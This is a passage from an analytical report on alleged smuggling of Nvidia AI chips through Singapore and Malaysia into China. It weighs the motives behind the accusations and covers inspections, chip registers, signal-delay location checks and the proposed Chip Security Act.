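Nvidia earns money on a chip no matter who ends up using it, so it gained something from smuggling even if it knew nothing about it. The amount was probably modest. CNAS's median estimate is that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. At $35,000 each, they would have cost about $4.9 billion, which is under 4% of Nvidia's fiscal 2025 revenue, and server makers would have kept part of that money.

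New export rules threatened far more of Nvidia's business. In spring 2025, Huang told members of the House that the Diffusion Rule would force the US chip industry to retreat from the rest of the world as it had from China, Nolan reported. He said at a trade show that spring that controls had cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from 95% to 50% (Tom's Hardware's *Export control was a failure*). If the US government accepted that chips were being smuggled through Southeast Asia, it had a reason to restrict sales there too, so Nvidia's stronger motive for playing down smuggling was to protect its lawful sales.

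Lawmakers wanted tighter rules, and a hearing on a scandal also brings attention to those who take part. In January 2025 the leaders of the House China committee cited Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue to argue for licensing. At the Senate hearing, Scott urged Huang to support export-control bills that three Republican senators hoped to attach to the annual defence bill. Warren said that Nvidia had lobbied successfully against such provisions the year before, and she used her opening statement to argue for wider regulation of AI.

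Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers and could benefit if they had fewer chips. In its submission, it asked the government to lower the number of chips that buyers in most countries could get without permission, which was then the equivalent of 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million. Microsoft, by contrast, sells cloud computing around the world and joined Nvidia in lobbying for looser rules, according to The National (2025).

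Anthropic has also accepted some cost for its position. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for the company, said that since September 2025 it had refused service to companies anywhere in the world majority-owned by entities in China and other restricted regions. This is some evidence that its security concerns were sincere. In the same document where it warned of smuggling, Anthropic also said that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek had made progress with chips bought before the controls took effect. A company that only wanted to make smuggling look as large as possible would probably have left that out.

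Singapore and Malaysia wanted to keep receiving chips, so their governments had reason to report little wrongdoing but also to show Washington that they were looking for it. Singapore repeated Nvidia's assurances on 1 February 2025, and its police raided 22 locations less than four weeks later. Malaysia said in March that it had found no evidence of the alleged shipments from Singapore, then introduced its permit rule in July. The desire for chips is consistent with all four actions, so it doesn't help much in deciding which official statements to believe.

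China would gain if the United States ended its controls. Its government has dismissed as baseless the allegation that Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, was an intelligence asset, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). That denial does not address whether Chinese companies obtained barred chips, which they could have done even if Alice Huang was not an intelligence asset.

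China's interests are also mixed. Jensen Huang told shareholders in June 2026 that he did not know whether China would allow imports of the H200, which the US government had by then agreed to license. One possible reason is that the Chinese government wants the controls to end but also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips.

### Testing the charge of pretext

The strongest reason to think the smuggling allegations were a pretext is that the US government was approving chip sales to China while it was making the allegations. In August 2025 it charged the owners of ALX Solutions over H100s, and it also licensed H20 sales to China in return for 15% of the revenue. In December it announced the Gatekeeper case, which concerned H100s and H200s. That same year it cleared the H200, which is better than the H100, for approved Chinese firms. The argument is that if the government had believed these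 chips were dangerous in Chinese hands, it would have blocked all sales of them.

The White House denies any inconsistency. A spokesperson told Newsweek that America's most advanced chips had to go to American innovators, not Chinese shell companies. This fits the policy only if "most advanced" means Blackwell, because the H200 was barred until the administration decided to license it.

The licences weaken the claim that every smuggled H100 was a grave threat, but they have no bearing on whether any were smuggled. A licence also lets the government choose the buyer, limit the quantity and set conditions, and smuggling bypasses all three controls. The government's share of H20 sales was too small to be a plausible motive for inventing a smuggling problem. Nvidia had taken in only about $60 million under the H20 licences by early 2026, so a 15% share would have been about $9 million.

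The lawmakers who complained most about smuggling generally opposed the licensed sales as well. The House committee's leaders asked for controls on the H20 in January 2025, and Senator Katie Britt told Huang that his support for selling older chips to China was "totally unacceptable". The inconsistency lies with the administration, which had its own reasons to treat Nvidia leniently. Huang confirmed at the hearing that the company gave $25 million to President Trump's ballroom project a couple of months before the administration allowed H200 sales, and Trump's investment accounts hold Nvidia shares. The White House says outside institutions manage those investments and denies any conflict of interest. If these ties influenced anyone, they more likely discouraged accusations than prompted them.

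The best evidence of the US government's good faith is that enforcement has hurt American companies. In the year to May 2026, BIS announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over semiconductor technology sent to China, according to Fortune (2026). It fined Applied Materials, a US maker of chip-making equipment, $252 million, twice the value of the goods. The design-software company Cadence agreed to pay $95 million and admitted that employees had transferred technology to a Chinese university. US prosecutors have also charged a co-founder of Super Micro. A government using smuggling as an excuse to favour its own industry would have little reason to pursue these cases. The guilty pleas also rest on what the defendants admitted, regardless of officials' motives.

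There is also a case that Nvidia acted in good faith. It listed Megaspeed four months before the newspaper investigation, though after the Commerce Department had asked for records. It also relied on server makers for much of its information about final users. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House China committee, did not believe Huang's answers about Megaspeed, but said they showed that Nvidia "really didn't know where the chips were ending up". Not knowing is different from lying, though it may be a serious failing in a company that assured the public there was nothing to find.

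The general accusation that smugglers were getting barred Nvidia chips into China was sound, but some of the arguments for it were mistaken. The Singapore revenue figure is weak evidence of diversion, and the House committee's newsletter carelessly stated, before Nvidia had answered the committee's questions, that chips had been diverted to DeepSeek. Proving bad faith would require evidence that the accusers did not believe what they said, and none appears to have been published.

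### Two claims from interested companies

Two American AI companies with a similar interest in restricting Chinese rivals made accusations in early 2025, and these have fared very differently.

Anthropic's claim about shell companies and hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips was largely correct, though Nvidia may have been right when it pointed to Anthropic's commercial motive in May 2025. Hsu has admitted his part in a scheme worth at least $160 million, and Sun has pleaded guilty in the Super Micro case, in which a Southeast Asian company allegedly posed as the end user.

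Alexandr Wang of Scale AI said in January 2025 that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s. Nearly two years later, nobody has published a record of them, and SemiAnalysis and Reuters's sources both put the number far lower. Wang's figure could still be right, since no outsider has counted DeepSeek's machines, but little evidence supports it.

Anyone judging the two claims by motive alone would have accepted or rejected both. Motive is a good reason to ask for records, whether from an accuser or from a company that denies the accusation.

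## Inspections, serial numbers and location checks

Trade records and company statements had not settled the main allegations, so US officials and researchers looked for ways to check where the chips were. BIS could already do this through post-shipment verifications, but it had few people to carry them out.

### Inspectors in Southeast Asia

In mid-2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had 12 export control officers in ten cities abroad. Its *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025) called this "far too few". Singapore was the only one of these cities in Southeast Asia, and it had at most three officers if each of the other nine had at least one. The Singapore office also covers Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Vietnam, the Philippines, Australia and New Zealand, according to the BIS *ECO* web page for the post.

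The Bureau of Industry and Security made 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the year to September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Officers posted abroad made about 88% of them, averaging about 135 each. At that pace, the Singapore office would have made between 135 and 405 checks across its eight countries, on controlled goods of every kind.

Only 54 of the worldwide checks were pre-licence checks, in which BIS looks into a buyer before the goods leave. The licence requirement BIS imposed for Singapore and Malaysia in November 2026 gives it more opportunities for such checks, but also a lot more work. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had already told Congress in July that enforcement staff were "spread too thin". In his testimony, *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), he asked for money to raise the number of enforcement officials overseas from 25 to 65.

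BIS has also failed to follow up some of the checks it ordered. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined 642 post-shipment verifications for China and Hong Kong from fiscal 2020 to 2024. BIS had left 99 of them open for months or years, and its officers had never carried out 23 of those. Managers found out only through the audit. In fiscal 2024 BIS selected 174 of nearly 1.8 million exports to China and Hong Kong for a visit, or about one in 10,000. The audit did not cover Southeast Asia.

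### Why the host government matters

An American export control officer has no police powers in Malaysia or Singapore and needs the owner's permission to enter a data centre. The host government could stop the visit, but it could also help, because its police can get a search warrant. Megaspeed agreed to the BIS visit of June 2025, and Singaporean officers took part.

If a company refuses access, BIS can rate the check "unverified", as it does when an officer cannot find the company. BIS may then put the company on a watch list, but the rating does not show that anyone diverted goods.

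Both host governments became more active in November 2026. Malaysia's trade ministry was working with customs to find out whether Megaspeed's local subsidiary had re-exported chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026). Singapore has no legal duty to enforce American chip controls, but it was setting up a mechanism with the United States to help enforce them, as The Star's *Singapore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (2026) reported.

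Inspections are nearly useless for resolving the DeepSeek dispute because they require the Chinese government's consent. It is very unlikely to let American officers search a data centre in Inner Mongolia for smuggled Blackwell chips.

### How many servers an inspector has to see

Inspections could have done much more to settle the dispute over Megaspeed, and without an enormous staff. The company's 136,000 or so chips would fill 17,000 eight-chip servers. Suppose that 1% of these, or 170 servers, had gone to China. If inspectors picked 300 serial numbers at random and asked to see those machines, the chance of finding at least one missing would be:

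1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

If 10% were missing, the inspectors would be almost certain to notice. The company would then have to produce the missing machines.

The inspectors would have to take the serial numbers from the suppliers' delivery records, because Megaspeed could leave missing servers off its own list. They would also have to give little or no notice, because the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly had time to set up dummy servers before an inspection. To catch dummy servers, inspectors should switch on the machines they choose as well as read the labels.

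In November 2026 Megaspeed hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The result could be strong evidence in the company's favour if the lawyers compare the machines with the suppliers' records and publish the serial numbers. A total alone would be much less useful, because Megaspeed is paying for the census and a count of the chips present does not show how many should be there.

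### A register of serial numbers

The records that inspectors would need already exist, but the contract manufacturer, server maker, distributor and data-centre operator each hold only some of them. A register would have to combine these into one record for each server, containing:

- the serial numbers of the server and of every chip in it;
- each owner and the date of each sale;
- the declared end user and the address where the server should be;
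- any repair, replacement or disposal.

Somebody would also have to keep the record up to date. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, recommended making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be, even if the chip changes hands several times. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), had also suggested a central chip registry.

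Records of the 275,000 Nvidia AI chips that Epoch AI estimates were imported into Malaysia over two years would fit in a single spreadsheet. Getting every company to report would be much harder than storing the data. A Malaysian reseller may have no contract with Nvidia, and a distributor may not want a chip designer to see its customer list. Governments would probably have to make registration compulsory.

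Malaysian minister Johari Abdul Ghani said in December 2026 that the authorities were struggling to enforce new rules because they lacked proper records of chip customers in the country, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026). His government asked the United States for the importers' names, but US officials would themselves have to collect much of that information from server makers and distributors.

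A register would have quickly settled the dispute over Nvidia's Singapore revenue, since it would list the delivery address for every chip Nvidia billed to Singapore. It would also have helped in the fraud cases. If Aperia had registered its alleged sales of 917 servers to two other companies, the suppliers could have seen that it was not keeping the servers. Otherwise, the register would have shown Aperia as the owner of servers it could not produce.

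Investigators could have seen which suppliers kept delivering to Megaspeed after Nvidia stopped. McGuire suspects Aivres, the US affiliate of the Chinese server maker Inspur. American companies could sell chips to Aivres without a licence because the rules do not cover sales to Chinese firms inside the United States. Investigators could also have looked up the first buyer of the GB300 rack in Shanghai as soon as the rack's serial number appeared in a loan filing.

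But a register contains only what companies enter, and a buyer willing to lie to Dell about the end user would presumably enter false information there too. Someone would still have to check that the server was at the listed address.

### Measuring distance by signal delay

Satellite positioning is a poor way to do this. GPS signals often cannot get through the walls of a data centre, and a smuggler can fake them, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. Researchers have therefore concentrated on measuring how long a chip takes to answer a message. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a system of trusted "landmark" servers at known places. A check from Kuala Lumpur might work like this:

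1. The landmark server sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that belongs only to that chip, and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures the time that has passed.

A smuggler cannot record an answer in advance because the number is new each time. A dummy server in Malaysia could not answer in place of a chip in Shanghai unless someone had extracted the chip's key.

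Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond and have to go both ways, so:

greatest possible distance in km = 100 × time in milliseconds

Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a signal would take at least about 38 milliseconds to make the round trip between them. Ruling out the rest of China would require a stricter time limit, because Sanya, on the southern island of Hainan, is only about 1,900 km from Kuala Lumpur, or 19 milliseconds round trip.

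| Fastest answer received in Kuala Lumpur | Greatest possible distance | Where the chip could be |
|---|---|---|
| 5 milliseconds | 500 km | Malaysia or Singapore, but not China |
| 15 milliseconds | 1,500 km | most of Southeast Asia, but not Sanya or Shanghai |
| 30 milliseconds | 3,000 km | Malaysia or southern China, but not Shanghai |
| 60 milliseconds | 6,000 km | Malaysia or almost anywhere in China |

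These limits are based on the speed of signals in fibre. Radio signals travel about 50% faster, so a very cautious regulator would lower the limit for Shanghai to 25 milliseconds.

A fast response is strong evidence that the chip is near the server, but a slow one proves very little. A chip in Kuala Lumpur may respond slowly because it is on a congested network or behind security equipment, or because its traffic passes through another country. The server can repeat the test and keep the fastest result, but some chips that have not been smuggled will still respond slowly. Others will not respond at all because their owners have switched them off or keep them on a closed network.

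Suppose that 100,000 chips are supposed to be in Malaysia, but 1,000 of them are in Shanghai. If 95% of the chips actually in Malaysia respond quickly, the check clears 94,050 chips. That leaves 5,950, of which only 1,000, or about 17%, are in China. That evidence would be too weak to convict an owner fairly, but inspectors would have 5,950 chips to look for instead of 100,000, and they could start with the buildings where many chips had failed to respond.

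### What location checks would cost, and what they would miss

CSET compared five types of check: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. It judged whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and found that only physical inspections and signal-delay checks met all four criteria. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, CSET's Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner that the researchers had simulated more than 10 million scenarios. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than delay checks in any of them. CSET still recommended inspections for following up leads, and thought the shortcomings of delay checks had received too little attention.

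IAPS put the cost of setting up a software-based system and maintaining it for several years at under $1 million. Transformer cites another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even $12.5 million would buy only about 360 chips at the $35,000 apiece implied by Megaspeed's purchases.

The method offers limited visibility during shipping and warehousing, which is when many of the alleged diversions took place, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026). To track servers at this stage, US authorities hid devices in selected shipments they considered high-risk, according to a Reuters report relayed in SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025). A tracker could have shown Singapore's police where a server went after Malaysia, but only if officials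 had suspected that shipment beforehand and nobody had found the device.

Delay checks could have come close to refuting the most serious suspicion about Megaspeed, that its chips were in China. If nearly all of the chips had responded to a server in Malaysia or Indonesia within a few milliseconds, few could have been in China. The checks would not have accounted for the unopened boxes that Nvidia's staff found, or shown whether a Chinese group controlled the company.

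Location checks would have been less useful in DeepSeek's case. A fast response to a check could show that a Blackwell chip was in Malaysia, but not whether DeepSeek or another customer was using it, and DeepSeek could have rented it lawfully. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* similarly objects that a chip's location means something only in context. It also argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale. Export enforcement would not need real-time tracking, though, because a weekly check would be enough to notice that a data centre had lost 1,000 chips.

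### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original bill would have required advanced chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export and required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. It would have taken effect within 180 days. In October, Cotton (2025) asked the Commerce Department to consider testing anti-diversion software and firmware with willing companies in Malaysia. He suggested faster customs clearance for chips equipped with it.

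The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a weaker version in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). This version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose the method. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reported that the options include inspections, statements by companies and signal-delay checks. The department could therefore apply the law without measuring any chip's location. If it accepted company statements, it would rely on the same kind of evidence that failed in the fraud cases.

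Rehman, a blogger with no legal background, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, not random ones. This is a good objection because a company that knows the inspection date can move or replace its servers.

The act was not law in early December 2026. Congress was considering adding it and two other chip-security bills to the annual defence bill. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*), and Rehman expected the final text in December. On 5 December, McGuire thought Congress would probably pass three export-control measures by the end of the year. Two of these are the AI Overwatch Act, which would write the ban on selling Blackwell chips to China into law for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would tighten controls on chip-making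 equipment. Neither would help officials find a chip that had already left the factory.

Even if the Chip Security Act passes in December, the department will have until late 2027 to impose the requirement. In the committee's version, the requirement applies when someone exports a chip or transfers it to a new owner. The act would not cover a server that reached Malaysia in 2024 and stayed with the same owner, so it would do little to settle the existing disputes.

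### Nvidia's software and China's complaint

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions that they could do the tracking, though they never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

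Foster's account is plausible because Nvidia already had much of the technology. Its chips can sign messages to prove their identity, and researchers have demonstrated location checks on H100s. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) adds that Nvidia would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. An honest cloud company could use the software to support its denials, but a smuggler would have no reason to install it. The software would therefore have settled the Megaspeed dispute only if Megaspeed had used it and shared the results.

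Nvidia also had a commercial reason to avoid being associated with tracking. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in the H20. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and claimed that technology for locating Nvidia's chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. It published no technical evidence of a backdoor, a hidden way for an outsider to get into a system. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches and that adding them would be a bad idea.

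The complaint combined location tracking with access to customers' data and remote shutdown. A delay check tracks a chip roughly, without needing access to the customer's data or the ability to switch the chip off. The Chip Security Act does not require a kill switch either. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the Center for AI Safety, claims that the act "explicitly forbids" such mechanisms, but the clause it quotes states only that nobody may read the act as requiring them.

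Foreign customers may still worry that software that reports a chip's location could later do more than that. Industry groups called the tracking requirements "burdensome" in July 2025, and some critics argue that the requirements could push buyers towards Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. CSET recommended that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Nvidia could also let outside experts inspect the software, so that customers in Malaysia would not have to rely on Nvidia's account of what their chips were sending.
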